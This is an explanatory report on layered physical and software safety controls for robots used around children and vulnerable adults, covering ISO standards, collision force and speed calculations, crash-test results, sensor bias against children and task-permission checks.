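# Layered safety controls for robots around children and vulnerable adults

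## Robots in schools and care settings, and what factory defaults leave open

Layered safety controls are separate safeguards between a machine and the people near it, each able to prevent or reduce harm even when another has failed. Factories have long protected workers from robots in this way, using a fence, a speed limit and a stop button for the same machine. Schools, hospitals and care homes now face a similar problem, as companies offer them robots that talk, roll or walk. The manufacturer chose the safety settings for a general user, but the person beside the robot may be a six-year-old child or an 86-year-old with dementia.

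Schools and care providers have a duty, called safeguarding in Britain, to protect children and vulnerable adults from harm, abuse and neglect. Vulnerable adults are those who, because of age, illness or disability, are less able to avoid, recognise or report harm. How much a site has to add to the manufacturer's settings depends a good deal on the kind of robot it uses.

### Kinds of robot

A seated talking humanoid has a lifelike head and torso and stays in one place. One example is Sally, the Realbotix robot that a school district in Salamanca, New York, agreed to buy and then put on hold (Marcelo, 2026). It has silicone skin and hair, according to PCWPlus' *Robot tanársegéd érkezik egy New York-i iskolába*, a Hungarian news report, and it gestures, imitates facial expressions and answers pupils in natural language. The speech of such robots typically comes from a foundation model, a large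 AI model trained on broad data. A robot like this can touch only someone within reach of its arms, but it might say a very wide range of things.

Tabletop social robots are smaller and closer to toys. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes My Special Aflac Duck, which entertains and distracts children during cancer treatment. A child can pretend to care for the duck or carry out medical procedures on it. The company delivers the duck only to licensed health care facilities it has authorised.

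Telepresence robots stand in for pupils who cannot attend school. The AV1, from the Norwegian company No Isolation, has a camera, a microphone and a speaker. Warwickshire County Council says that sound travels both ways but video only one way, so the absent pupil can see the class without being seen. The robot can turn its head but cannot move around, so classmates carry it between lessons. Booth reports in *How robots are helping anxious pupils go back to school* that more than 700 schools had used one since 2018. German classrooms had 279 of them by November 2022, mostly bought for €3,900 each, according to *Staying connected*, a study of such robots in Germany and Japan.

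Wheeled robots scrub floors, carry goods or patrol grounds. One example is Knightscope's K5, an American security robot that weighs well over 100 kg. These robots may never speak to anyone, and most of the people they pass had no say in whether they were put there.

The walking humanoid is the newest of these and the hardest to make safe. It has to keep balancing to stay upright, so cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine harmless, creates a new danger. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva warned in Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. Agility, an Oregon manufacturer, has its robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto parts factory, but a classroom has no equivalent. Humanoids of some kind are nonetheless reaching younger children. La Tecnica della Scuola's *I robot umanoidi entrano in una scuola primaria*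 reported their arrival in an Italian primary school, one as the teacher's assistant.

### Four groups of harm

The most obvious hazards are contact and falls. A robot can strike a person, trap a finger in a joint or topple over. A small robot is safer, but only up to a point. The makers of Pupper, a small four-legged robot, count its low weight as a protection, yet they still warn users to keep their hands away from the moving legs and off the motors, which can get hot enough to burn skin. Even a stationary robot can cause injury, because an unsteady resident can break a hip by tripping over a low machine or stepping back from it in surprise.

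Harmful speech or advice is harder to define. A robot might give a child dangerous instructions, frighten a confused adult or offer wrong medical information. It might also use a child's attachment to sell something. An American Scientist article takes this possibility seriously because children have already run up large bills inside games. A robot can also do harm by saying too little. The same article cites a 2016 study by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which children disclosed bullying more readily to a robot interviewer than to a human one. If a child tells a robot about abuse and the robot replies pleasantly but passes nothing on, the school has missed a disclosure it had a duty to act on. *Humanoid Robots as Teachers and a Proposed Code of Practice* (Newton and Newton, 2019) adds that nobody has settled whether the teacher, the school or the manufacturer is responsible for a robot's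 mistakes. Both articles discuss what could happen more than what has happened, and both predate robots that speak through large language models.

Most of the documented privacy problems involve toys. In 2017 hackers were able to access two million voice recordings of children and parents that the maker of Cloud Pets had stored with weak protection. That year Germany also banned the My Friend Cayla doll as an illegal eavesdropping device. Robots in health care had produced no comparable problem when American Scientist published its article, perhaps because the rules there are tighter or because hackers and advertisers saw little to gain. Classroom robots, unlike the dolls, can build a profile of each pupil from months of answers. Newton and Newton point out that storing such a profile without consent may break data protection law.

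People also misuse robots. One parent told Booth that her child, who has long covid, used an AV1 only twice because classmates were disruptive and shook it. Children hit and torment social robots often enough that South Korean researchers built Shelly, a robotic tortoise that withdraws into its shell for a while after a hard blow. Misuse by adults is less obvious. If a carer leaves a lonely resident with a companion robot for the afternoon and counts that as company, the robot's sensors will not detect the misuse.

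Research covers these harms unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a scoping review published in December 2025, started from 3,973 database records and kept 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concern physical safety. Ethical and social questions come second, with fewer studies on cybersecurity and on standards. The field is young, with 50 of the 121 studies dating from 2025. The review also cites an earlier survey by Arents and colleagues of research on people working alongside robots. More than half of the studies in that survey referred to no safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures during their experiments. Because the review included only humanoids, it cannot show how well researchers have covered floor scrubbers or delivery carts. The uneven coverage matters for a talking humanoid because its main dangers lie in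 the areas with less research.

### The user a manufacturer has in mind

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) rule out using Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, near "children or others who may not appreciate the hazards", except where the robot's documentation provides for it. Customers must let only trained people operate the robot. The manual for Spot's arm defines the user as an organisation that is subject to workplace safety rules and works with the manufacturer to reduce residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. This definition suits a factory much better than a nursery. Makers of social robots do have children in mind, but even they design for a typical child in a typical room.

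The assumption fails partly because people's bodies differ. A hard edge at the height of an adult's thigh is level with a small child's chest or face. Older people have thinner skin and weaker bones, and a push that a healthy adult would recover from with one step can make them fall.

Children move abruptly and in groups. They run, turn back, and drop to the ground to pick something up. An adult with dementia may walk straight towards a moving machine or stop in front of it. A risk assessment, the written analysis of what could cause harm at a site and what reduces it, has to allow for this behaviour. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* notes that the traditional methods come from static industrial settings and don't handle unpredictable human behaviour well.

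Trusting a robot makes children less cautious with it. Newton and Newton report from earlier studies that children can believe a robot has feelings, comfort it and tell it secrets. The evidence is mixed on whether making a robot look less human would solve this. In two experiments that the 2025 review describes, young children trusted a humanoid more than a plainer robot only when they could compare the two directly. When one robot was the sole source of information, its appearance made no difference, and most classrooms with a robot will have only one.

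American Scientist treats children as unable to give genuinely informed consent to a robot collecting data about them, and leaves open whether a parent's consent protects their long-term interests. Problems can also go unreported, because manufacturers learn about faults from customers who write in. A pupil who does not speak, or a resident who has forgotten the incident by lunchtime, will not report that the robot frightened them. A first month without complaints is therefore weak evidence that a new robot is causing no distress.

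### Factory defaults

A factory default is a setting the manufacturer gives a robot, before the site changes anything. It may be a top speed, a microphone that is always on, a list of forbidden topics or a rule about who can log in. In a talking robot, part of the behaviour may come from another company that supplies the foundation model.

Factory defaults can be good. No Isolation built the AV1 so that the app takes no screenshots or recordings, only one phone or tablet can connect to each robot, and the robot's head and eyes light up when the pupil is connected, so a teacher can tell whether someone is watching. But the software can't control the room at the other end. A parent can sit beside the pupil and see the whole class, or film the screen with a second phone, and the teacher would not know because the video is one-way. No Isolation addresses this with a template misuse policy in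 which families agree to do neither, and it also offers schools a template risk assessment.

Much of what a factory default leaves open depends on local details. The manufacturer can fix what the robot does, within limits, but does not know how old the pupils are, how wide the corridor is, who has a history of running off, or how many staff are on duty at 3:30 p.m.

### The order of risk reduction

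Machine safety has a settled answer to the question of which safeguard should come first. It is in ISO 12100, the basic standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it has three steps. Keyence's *3-step Method*, an explanation from a Japanese sensor maker, lists them in order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or shrinks it through the shape, weight, speed or materials of the machine.
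2. Protective devices, such as guards and sensors that stop the machine, together with complementary measures such as an emergency stop, a control that a person presses to halt dangerous movement. The standard's own word for guards and similar devices is "safeguarding", which has nothing to do with the duty of schools and care providers.
3. Information for use: warnings, signs and the instruction handbook.

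The order is practical because a light robot stays light whatever else fails, whereas even well-designed protective devices "may fail or be violated" (ISO, 2003), and people may not follow instructions. ISO has kept the three-step method through several editions of the standard and in a draft revision. The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, keeps a rule from the 2006 directive it replaces that manufacturers must follow the same sequence "in the order given", according to the text on Certifico, an Italian technical site. Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A child climbing onto a robot is surely foreseeable if the maker sells to schools, but this is debatable if the maker sells to warehouses and a school buys one anyway.

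The designer is responsible for all three steps. The opening pages of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical national edition of ISO 12100, show that the standard is written for people who develop machines. The organisation that uses the machine then adds safe working procedures, supervision, training and any extra safeguards it chooses. A school therefore works mainly with the measures that depend most on people remembering to do something. It has real influence over the first step only at purchase, when it can choose a lighter or slower robot, or none.

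ISO 12100 defines harm only as physical injury or damage to health. A stolen recording of a child's voice is neither, so a robot could satisfy every step in the standard and still leave a family's privacy exposed. Care robots have a further standard, ISO 13482, but schools and care settings cannot assume that a machine safety certificate covers all four groups of harm.

### A robot in a corridor

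As an example, later calculations use a hypothetical wheeled delivery robot that weighs 40 kg with its load and moves at 0.5 metres per second along a primary-school corridor. It weighs about twice as much as a typical six-year-old, so it may be less harmless than its speed suggests, which is a little over a third of an adult's walking pace.

| Measure | Who controls it | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
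| Safer design | Manufacturer; the school only through its choice of robot | Low weight, rounded edges, a motor that cannot go fast |
| Protective devices | Manufacturer; the school can add some | A bumper that stops the wheels on contact; a gate across the infants' wing |
| Information for use | Manufacturer writes it; the school has to follow it | A handbook that permits only dry, level floors |
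| The site's own measures | School | No deliveries while classes change rooms; a trained adult nearby |

Six layers are available beyond the defaults. Physical limits cap the robot's force and speed around a child and how close it can get. Software limits on movement check each action before the robot carries it out and can block it. Software limits on speech check and can block what a talking robot is about to say. Changed settings let the school switch off features, close areas to the robot, restrict accounts and control updates. Supervision lets a person, either in the corridor or watching remotely on a screen, notice trouble and step in. The decision to approve or refuse the deployment comes before the other five, and it is the only layer that can keep the robot out of the corridor altogether.

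## Physical limits on force, speed and distance

Engineers set physical limits on a robot in two ways. Force limiting allows occasional contact with people but keeps it gentle. Separation monitoring stops the robot before it reaches anyone. The distance at which the robot must begin to stop is called the separation distance.

Both methods come from factories. ISO published them in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification has four modes of operation: a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting (*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, 2023). Most of it was incorporated into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, when that standard was revised in February 2025 after nearly eight years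 of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The revision kept the contact limits unchanged, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, which critically reviews where those limits come from.

### How hard a robot may hit

The contact model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot and the other is the person, or the part of the person that the robot hits. The spring is the soft tissue at the point of contact. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from this picture step by step:

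1. A robot of mass m₁ moves at speed v towards a person of mass m₂ who is standing still. It carries kinetic energy of ½m₁v².
2. On contact the spring compresses, the robot slows and the person starts to move. At the moment of greatest compression both move together at m₁v/(m₁ + m₂), because the total momentum stays the same.
3. The pair now has less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), and it has gone into the spring.
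4. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives F = v√(μk).

For a given force limit F, the highest permitted speed is therefore:

**v = F/√(μk)**

The force peaks when compression is greatest, so the limit is the same whether the robot and the person then bounce apart or move together.

For the 40 kg corridor robot and a 20 kg child, μ is 13.3 kg. This example assumes a force limit of 200 N, roughly the child's own weight, and a k of 10,000 N/m, which means the tissue compresses by 1 cm for every 100 N. The permitted speed is then 0.55 m/s. The robot travels at 0.5 m/s, so it passes narrowly, with a peak force of about 183 N. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

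| Contact | Force limit | μ | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg robot, child free to move | 200 N | 13.3 kg | 0.55 m/s |
| 40 kg robot, child free to move | 100 N | 13.3 kg | 0.27 m/s |
| 40 kg robot, child against a wall | 200 N | 40 kg | 0.32 m/s |
| 40 kg robot, child against a wall | 100 N | 40 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| 400 kg robot, child free to move | 200 N | 19.0 kg | 0.46 m/s |
| 10 kg robot, child free to move | 200 N | 6.7 kg | 0.77 m/s |

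Halving the force limit halves the permitted speed. Mass matters less once the robot is much heavier than the child, and increasing the robot's mass from 40 kg to 400 kg lowers the permitted speed by only about a sixth.

A wall behind the child matters much more. The child cannot recoil, so the collision behaves as if the child were infinitely heavy, and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 does not model this case separately. It sets one force limit for slow, sustained contact and another, at least twice as high, for contact lasting less than half a second. Zanella and colleagues argue that designers should use the stricter wall calculation wherever a person could get trapped. Trapping is a realistic possibility in a corridor lined with coat pegs and lockers. If the limit for a brief knock is 200 N, the limit for sustained pressure is 100 N at most, and the robot would have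 to slow to 0.16 m/s when passing a child.

The speed in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the child approach each other, so it includes the child's own movement. If the child walks towards the corridor robot at 1.1 m/s, the closing speed is 1.6 m/s and the formula gives a peak force of about 580 N. If the child runs at 3 m/s, it gives nearly 1,300 N. These figures are rough because real tissue would not behave like a simple spring at such forces, but they are several times the assumed limit. Stopping the robot would reduce the running child's figure only to about 1,100 N, so a force limit set for a child who is standing still gives little protection to one who runs into the machine.

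The formula also permits a higher speed for lighter people, because a light body moves out of the way sooner and its tissue compresses less. With the same F and k, the permitted speed for a 75 kg adult is 0.39 m/s, which is lower than the child's. Any extra protection for a child therefore has to come from a lower force limit. A person pushed out of the way may also fall over. Zanella and colleagues note that a heavy robot can carry far more energy into a collision than the tissue absorbs, and that the remainder can throw the person into further motion. The speed formula does not account for this motion.

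Mass is one of the harder inputs to estimate in the ISO calculation. ISO counts a forearm as 2 kg, although an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm moves with it. It counts a thigh as the whole body, 75 kg, because a standing person cannot pull their legs away. For the robot, ISO counts half the moving mass plus the load, an approximation that suits an arm bolted to a base better than a cart in which everything moves. Experiments that Zanella and colleagues cite found this approximation too cautious in many arm positions, though in some it could also fail to account for local hazards. This matters for the arms of a seated humanoid.

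The safe force also depends on the area of contact, because pain depends on pressure. The tabulated force limits assume a contact area of no more than one square centimetre. A broad padded bumper can press harder without causing pain. A clipboard sticking out of the delivery tray concentrates the force and lowers the safe limit, and the manufacturer will not have accounted for this in its calculation.

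Specialists can interpret the rules differently. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper with the same main title as the specification, sets out four interpretations of how to assess one type of contact, a sudden impact on a trapped body part. A school that receives a certificate of compliance should therefore ask which contact the supplier assessed, with what mass and against what surface.

### Whose pain set the limits

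The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe slowly against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Other values came from older recommendations by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The specification describes this as a small body of data and leaves the limits open to revision.

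Newer work has improved the measurements but has not tested a much wider range of people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* used real impacts instead of slow pressing, at two places on the body, but its 37 volunteers were aged 19 to 32, younger than most care home residents.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers installed robots, is intended for industrial workplaces, which it describes as places that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed in are "working adults". There appears to be no equivalent table of pain limits for children. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve tests that press a probe into young children until it hurts, so one may not be produced soon. Limits for frail older people can also be hard to set, because a limit based on the onset of pain depends on volunteers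 reporting pain promptly, and some people with dementia cannot do that.

A site can set a lower force limit than the adult one. Halving the adult limit is easy to explain and halves the robot's speed, but the factor of two is a guess about how much less force children's bodies can tolerate.

Adult pain thresholds are easily applied to robots meant for children. *Development of Dual-Arm Human Companion Robots That Can Dance* describes a robot that its developers want to roam a kindergarten and teach children to dance. To test its safety, they had the arm strike downwards, without padding, onto a force sensor fixed to a desk. The average peak force over 20 attempts, excluding outliers, was 94.6 N, which they judged to be below human pain thresholds. The test was harsh in some ways, since a fixed sensor cannot recoil and gravity added to the blow. But if the thresholds were for adults, as published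 thresholds generally are, the result does not show whether the blow would hurt a four-year-old. Excluding outliers is also an odd choice in a safety test, because the hardest blow is the most likely to hurt a child.

### Crash tests with child and adult dummies

Pain is a cautious measure, so a school will also want to know at what speed a robot could break a bone. The best direct evidence comes from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. They drove a wheeled mobility device into dummies on a concrete floor at a Swiss car-crash laboratory. The child dummy represented a three- to five-year-old, about a metre tall and weighing 15 kg, and the adult dummy an average American man of 81.5 kg. The device weighed 60 kg on its own, similar to a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

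A rail system drove the device at about 1.0, 1.5 or 3.1 m/s. The top speed represented a robot and a pedestrian moving towards each other, each at roughly walking pace. The device hit the child dummy 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy five times, always on the lower legs.

| Injury | Weight of device | Estimated risk at 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Child: serious head injury | 133 kg | 14% |
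| Child: serious neck injury | 133 kg | 20% |
| Child: serious chest injury | 133 kg | 51% |
| Child: serious chest injury | 60 kg | 32% |
| Adult: broken shin bone | 133 kg | 33% |

Car-safety assessors treat a 5% chance of serious injury as acceptable and a 20% chance as unacceptable, so both chest figures are well above what they would allow. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the child dummy's head and chest showed no significant risk of serious injury, but the adult shin had a fracture risk of 8% at the lower speed and 15% at the higher. In the same study, the fracture risk is 1.7 to 1.9 times higher for people over 70, which would raise the 8% risk at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, to about 13 to 15%.

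The falls are more worrying because the robot's speed made little difference to them. In 7 of the 14 child trials, and in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the floor would more likely than not have caused a serious head injury. When the body folded and a shoulder landed first, the fall would not have seriously injured the head. A dummy cannot step back or grab a handrail, so the tests show how badly a fall might injure someone but not how often a robot would cause one.

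Paez-Granados and Billard also fitted a computer model to their head-impact results and used it to simulate changes to the robot. Above 20 kg, extra robot weight made little difference to the severity of a child's head injury, which matches the pattern the contact formula produces. Robots under 10 kg were much safer. Compared with hard nylon, a rubber covering cut the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82%, while a stiff carbon-fibre shell raised the level of injury by 15%. Limiting speed near vulnerable people was the most effective measure, followed by a softer covering. A school can ask for a padded robot, which works on the same principle as the rubber surface under a climbing frame.

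At low speeds, the model predicted a greater risk of injury than the dummy tests indicated. For children aged 3 to 12, it predicted a 5% risk of skull fracture at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. For children under 18 kg, it predicted concussion from a blow to the head even when the robot was moving at only 0.15 m/s. That calculation appears to assume a pedestrian walking into the robot at 1.5 m/s, so it doesn't mean that a robot moving this slowly would concuss a child who is standing still. But the child's speed matters as well as the robot's. If a child walks at 1.1 m/s into the corridor robot moving at 0.5 m/s, the closing speed is 1.6 m/s, just above the speed at which the child dummy came through without serious injury.

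The crash tests also provide a rough check on the stiffness of 10,000 N/m assumed in the earlier example. The 60 kg robot pressed on the child dummy's chest with a peak force of about 1,260 N at 3.1 m/s. If the dummy's whole 15 kg counts as the mass, the contact formula gives a stiffness of about 13,800 N/m, so the assumed value looks reasonable. But using the higher value lowers the corridor robot's permitted speed from 0.55 to 0.47 m/s, and the robot no longer passes. Its original margin of about a tenth is too small to rely on because the stiffness is so uncertain.

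These figures deserve some caution. The tests used one child dummy and one adult dummy, both of standard build. Injury data for young children are so scarce that the researchers scaled the risks from adult data, and the child dummy's chest is stiffer than a real child's. They could not assess internal brain injury. No one seems to have run comparable tests since with child dummies of other sizes or with a dummy built like a frail 85-year-old.

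### How far away the robot must begin to stop

According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), most versions of force limiting assume that contact could happen at any moment, so the robot moves very slowly even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers therefore use separation monitoring while people are at a distance and force limiting once they come close. Elderly-care robots use the same few measures, which *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* lists as limits on speed or energy, safety zones, separation distances and guiding the robot away from people.

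To work out a separation distance, engineers add up everything that moves between the instant a person comes into the sensor's view and the instant the robot is at rest:

**separation distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's braking distance + margins**

Suppose the corridor robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake evenly from 0.5 m/s. The person keeps moving for all 0.7 seconds. The robot travels at full speed for the first 0.2 seconds, then averages half that speed until it stops.

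| Term | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel in 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 2.10 m |
| Robot's travel in 0.2 s of reaction | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.125 m | 0.125 m |
| Total before margins | 1.35 m | 2.33 m |

One added margin allows for a hand or foot that gets past the edge of the sensor's view before the sensor detects it. Others cover errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

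The person's movement accounts for most of the distance, and for nine tenths of it in the case of the running child. A distance calculated for walking adults is therefore about a metre too short for that child. The draft revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), refers designers to ISO 13855, a standard on how quickly people approach machinery. A footnote adds that designers must consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

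Slowing the robot shortens its own stopping distance and also gives the child less time to move toward it. At 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot stops in half the time, and the total distance the robot and a running child cover falls from 2.33 m to 1.43 m. If a freshly mopped floor doubles the braking time at the original speed to a full second, the total grows to 3.95 m. A commissioning test, which checks the robot at its actual site before people use it, should measure the stopping distance with a full load on the most slippery floor the robot will cross.

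In a corridor, a child may run out of a classroom one metre ahead, straight at the robot. The two collide after about 0.3 seconds, when the robot has barely begun to brake and is still moving at about 0.4 m/s. Better sensors on the robot could not detect the child any earlier, so the site has to use other measures, such as a lower speed near doorways or a timetable that keeps the robot out of the corridor when classes change.

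Even a correct separation distance guarantees only that the robot will be stationary when someone reaches it. A child can still run into a 40 kg robot stopped in the middle of a corridor. That may be no worse than running into a cupboard, but children usually know where the cupboards are, and a robot may stop somewhere they don't expect.

### Sensors that miss children

The calculation starts when the robot detects a person. Many mobile robots detect people with cameras and trained software, which detects adults more reliably than children.

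*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from vehicle-mounted cameras. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight did worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The researchers kept only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the pictures were not unusually hard.

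The detectors missed more people in poor light, and they missed children most often. The miss rate rose from 41% by day to 63% at night for children, and from 19% to 38% for adults. This may also matter for care homes with adult residents if a delivery robot uses dimmed corridors at night.

A better detector reduces the gap between detection rates for adults and children but does not eliminate it. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the test, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. A supplier that quotes a single accuracy figure for "people" could be unintentionally hiding a difference this large.

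The likely cause is that children take up less of the image. Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image, as the children were. The figures are therefore hard to apply to a school. A child two metres from a corridor robot fills far more of the frame than a child across a road, so the gap may well shrink indoors. But a camera mounted low on a robot may see only part of a child, or a child half hidden behind a friend. The study also counted misses per image, and a robot's camera takes many images each second. A detector that misses a child in one image may find them in a later one, but every tenth of a second of delay adds 0.35 m to the distance needed for a runner.

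*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also found that detectors perform clearly worse on children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier evidence that detectors miss children more often, and tests eight detectors on people in different poses and partly hidden from view. All of this work concerns street scenes for self-driving cars. A test in a real school corridor, with children crouching, crawling and walking in a crowd, would be far more useful to a head teacher.

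A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so the robot can stop without first recognising a child as a person. However, many scanners cover only one flat plane at a fixed height, so a child lying on the floor may be below the beam and an outstretched arm above it. A contact bumper detects some of what the scanner misses, so there is good reason to use both.

In a school, it seems better for a robot to treat everyone in the building as a running child. This makes the robot somewhat slower, but it does not need to classify anyone. Paez-Granados and Billard instead suggest that robots should recognise vulnerable people by age and adjust their behaviour around them. The extra protection would then depend on software correctly identifying the people it is worst at finding, and a camera would classify pupils by age all day.

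### Emergency stops and falling humanoids

An emergency stop works only if a person presses it, whereas a sensor triggers a protective stop automatically. The machine can lose power at once, brake under power and then lose it, or come to rest with its motors still on to hold its position.

Almost any of these will work for the corridor robot, because it stays upright without power and brakes that engage when the power fails will keep it from rolling. A stopped robot may still be pressing a child against the lockers, so staff need to be able to push it away by hand. The school should check that the brakes have a release and that more than one person knows where it is. The draft of ISO 13482 has a section on moving a robot in an emergency. The button is not a substitute for a sensor, because an adult has to notice the danger and reach the button first.

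A walking humanoid is the exception, because it needs its motors to stay upright. They make constant small corrections at the ankles and hips, much as a standing person's muscles do. While it walks, its centre of mass passes beyond the foot that supports it, and only the next step prevents a fall. If the motors lose power, the joints go slack and the robot falls in whichever direction it was leaning. A flat battery or a failed motor can have the same effect, even if nobody presses the stop button.

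A fall can involve much more energy than a slow collision. A 60 kg humanoid 1.6 m tall that topples like a rigid pole would release about 470 joules, while the corridor robot carries 5 joules at 0.5 m/s. The humanoid's head would hit the floor, or a child, at nearly 7 m/s, more than twice the highest speed in the crash tests. This is close to the worst case, because a real humanoid would probably crumple at the knees and land more slowly. But even a robot that is standing still, and therefore well within any speed limit, could fall.

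For a gentler stop, the robot can crouch or sit down before its motors switch off. This takes time, and the motors, sensors and balance software must all work throughout. If someone pressed the button because one of them had failed, the gentler stop may not work either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* identifies control methods that cope with faults and falls as a recent research trend, and finds that safety standards lag behind the technology.

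Until those methods have a track record, distance is the more dependable limit. A falling humanoid can reach about its own height in any direction, and further with its arms out. An overhead tether would catch it, and a barrier like Agility's cage keeps people out of range, but either would severely limit its use as the classroom assistant promised in the brochure. A seated humanoid avoids nearly all of this risk because it doesn't have to balance, though its arms may still drop when it loses power.

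### Which standards apply outside the factory

Suppliers are likely to mention ISO 10218, the most developed of the robot standards, but it does not cover schools. Its limits are meant for working adults in places closed to the public. The 2025 revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be shown to be collaborative, not the robot by itself. For example, an arm that is harmless when handing out foam blocks can be dangerous when handing out scissors. A claim that a robot is "collaborative" is therefore little guide to its safety in a particular classroom.

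ISO 13482 covers service robots, and the current edition dates from 2014. A draft revision, put to a vote in August 2024, applies to stationary, mobile and wearable robots in both personal and professional service. It addresses collisions, stability, power failure, mental stress and autonomous decision-making. It adds sections on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and drops those on robots that carry people.

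The draft's exclusions matter just as much to a school or care home. It leaves out robot toys, robots that count as medical devices, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h. Commercial floor-cleaning robots have a separate standard, IEC 63327, as do driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4. Three different sets of rules could apply in a care home with a floor scrubber, a delivery cart and a tabletop companion robot. It would be sensible to ask each supplier which standard the robot meets, then check that the standard covers that kind of robot.

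In June 2026, ISO's official project page, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting formal approval. A supplier that claimed at that time to meet "the new ISO 13482" was therefore referring to a draft.

Another project, ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at a much earlier stage. It was a working draft in April 2026 and would set common safety requirements for service and industrial robots. According to its scope, people of "any age or ability" may use service robots, a wider population than the 100 healthy adults in Mainz. But the draft excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 covers, so it is unlikely to give schools the missing force limits for children.

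## Software limits on what the robot may do

A robot can stay within every force and speed limit and still do something dangerous, such as leaving a mug of hot tea at the edge of a low table. To prevent this, software has to check what the robot is about to do as well as its force and speed.

### From a spoken command to the motors

Suppose a teacher tells a humanoid to "put the can on the table". In some recent robots, two AI models share the work. In Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model observes the room, talks to people and divides the job into steps (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and a short instruction into motor movements. Developers connect this model to the reasoning model as a "tool" (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The reasoning model moves the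 arm only by calling this tool. It sends a call such as "pick up the can", follows the progress on video and then sends the next call.

This division gives software several chances to block the command:

1. The reasoning model interprets the teacher's request. Software can compare the request with a list of permitted tasks.
2. The reasoning model writes a plan: go to the shelf, pick up the can, go to the table, put the can down. Software can check the plan against written rules.
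3. The action model and the motor controller turn each step into a stream of speeds and joint angles. A filter can correct an unsafe movement many times a second.

A guardrail is software that restricts what a foundation model may say or do. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action while the robot is working and can block or replace it. A filter for harmful language would not be enough here, because the teacher's sentence is polite no matter where the can ends up. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that text guardrails do not verify whether an action is physically safe.

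### A list of permitted tasks

The simplest check is a list of permitted tasks. If the list includes "carry light objects to a table" but not "give medicine", the robot may do the first but refuses the second, even if it has the skill. This is safer than a list of forbidden tasks, which would let the robot do anything nobody had thought to forbid.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would tie each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot with permission to carry meal trays in one care home would need a new permission for the home next door. Tasks in which the robot physically helps a person would require live supervision, and clinical tasks would stay with health staff. A robot that keeps learning on site would get less freedom to act alone, because after a month it may behave differently from the robot that the staff approved.

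One example is a care home resident who says, "Give me my insulin." The robot should refuse without upsetting the resident, tell the nursing staff and record what happened. A list of prohibited tasks makes the refusal easy once the software has classified the request as one for medication. Classification is harder if the resident asks for "my pen from the fridge", which could well mean an insulin pen.

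Each permission would start as provisional. For a robot working partly on its own in a care home, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. This allows one intervention in 400 hours, or about 12 weeks of full school days. They present these figures as unvalidated proposals. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs one every 100 hours on average, four times the permitted rate, would still pass about 9% of the time.

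### Checking the plan against written rules

A list of permitted tasks does not prevent the robot from carrying out a permitted task badly. Carrying objects is usually safe, for example, but it can be dangerous if the object is a kettle or the route crosses a wet floor. A plan checker looks at details such as the object and the route.

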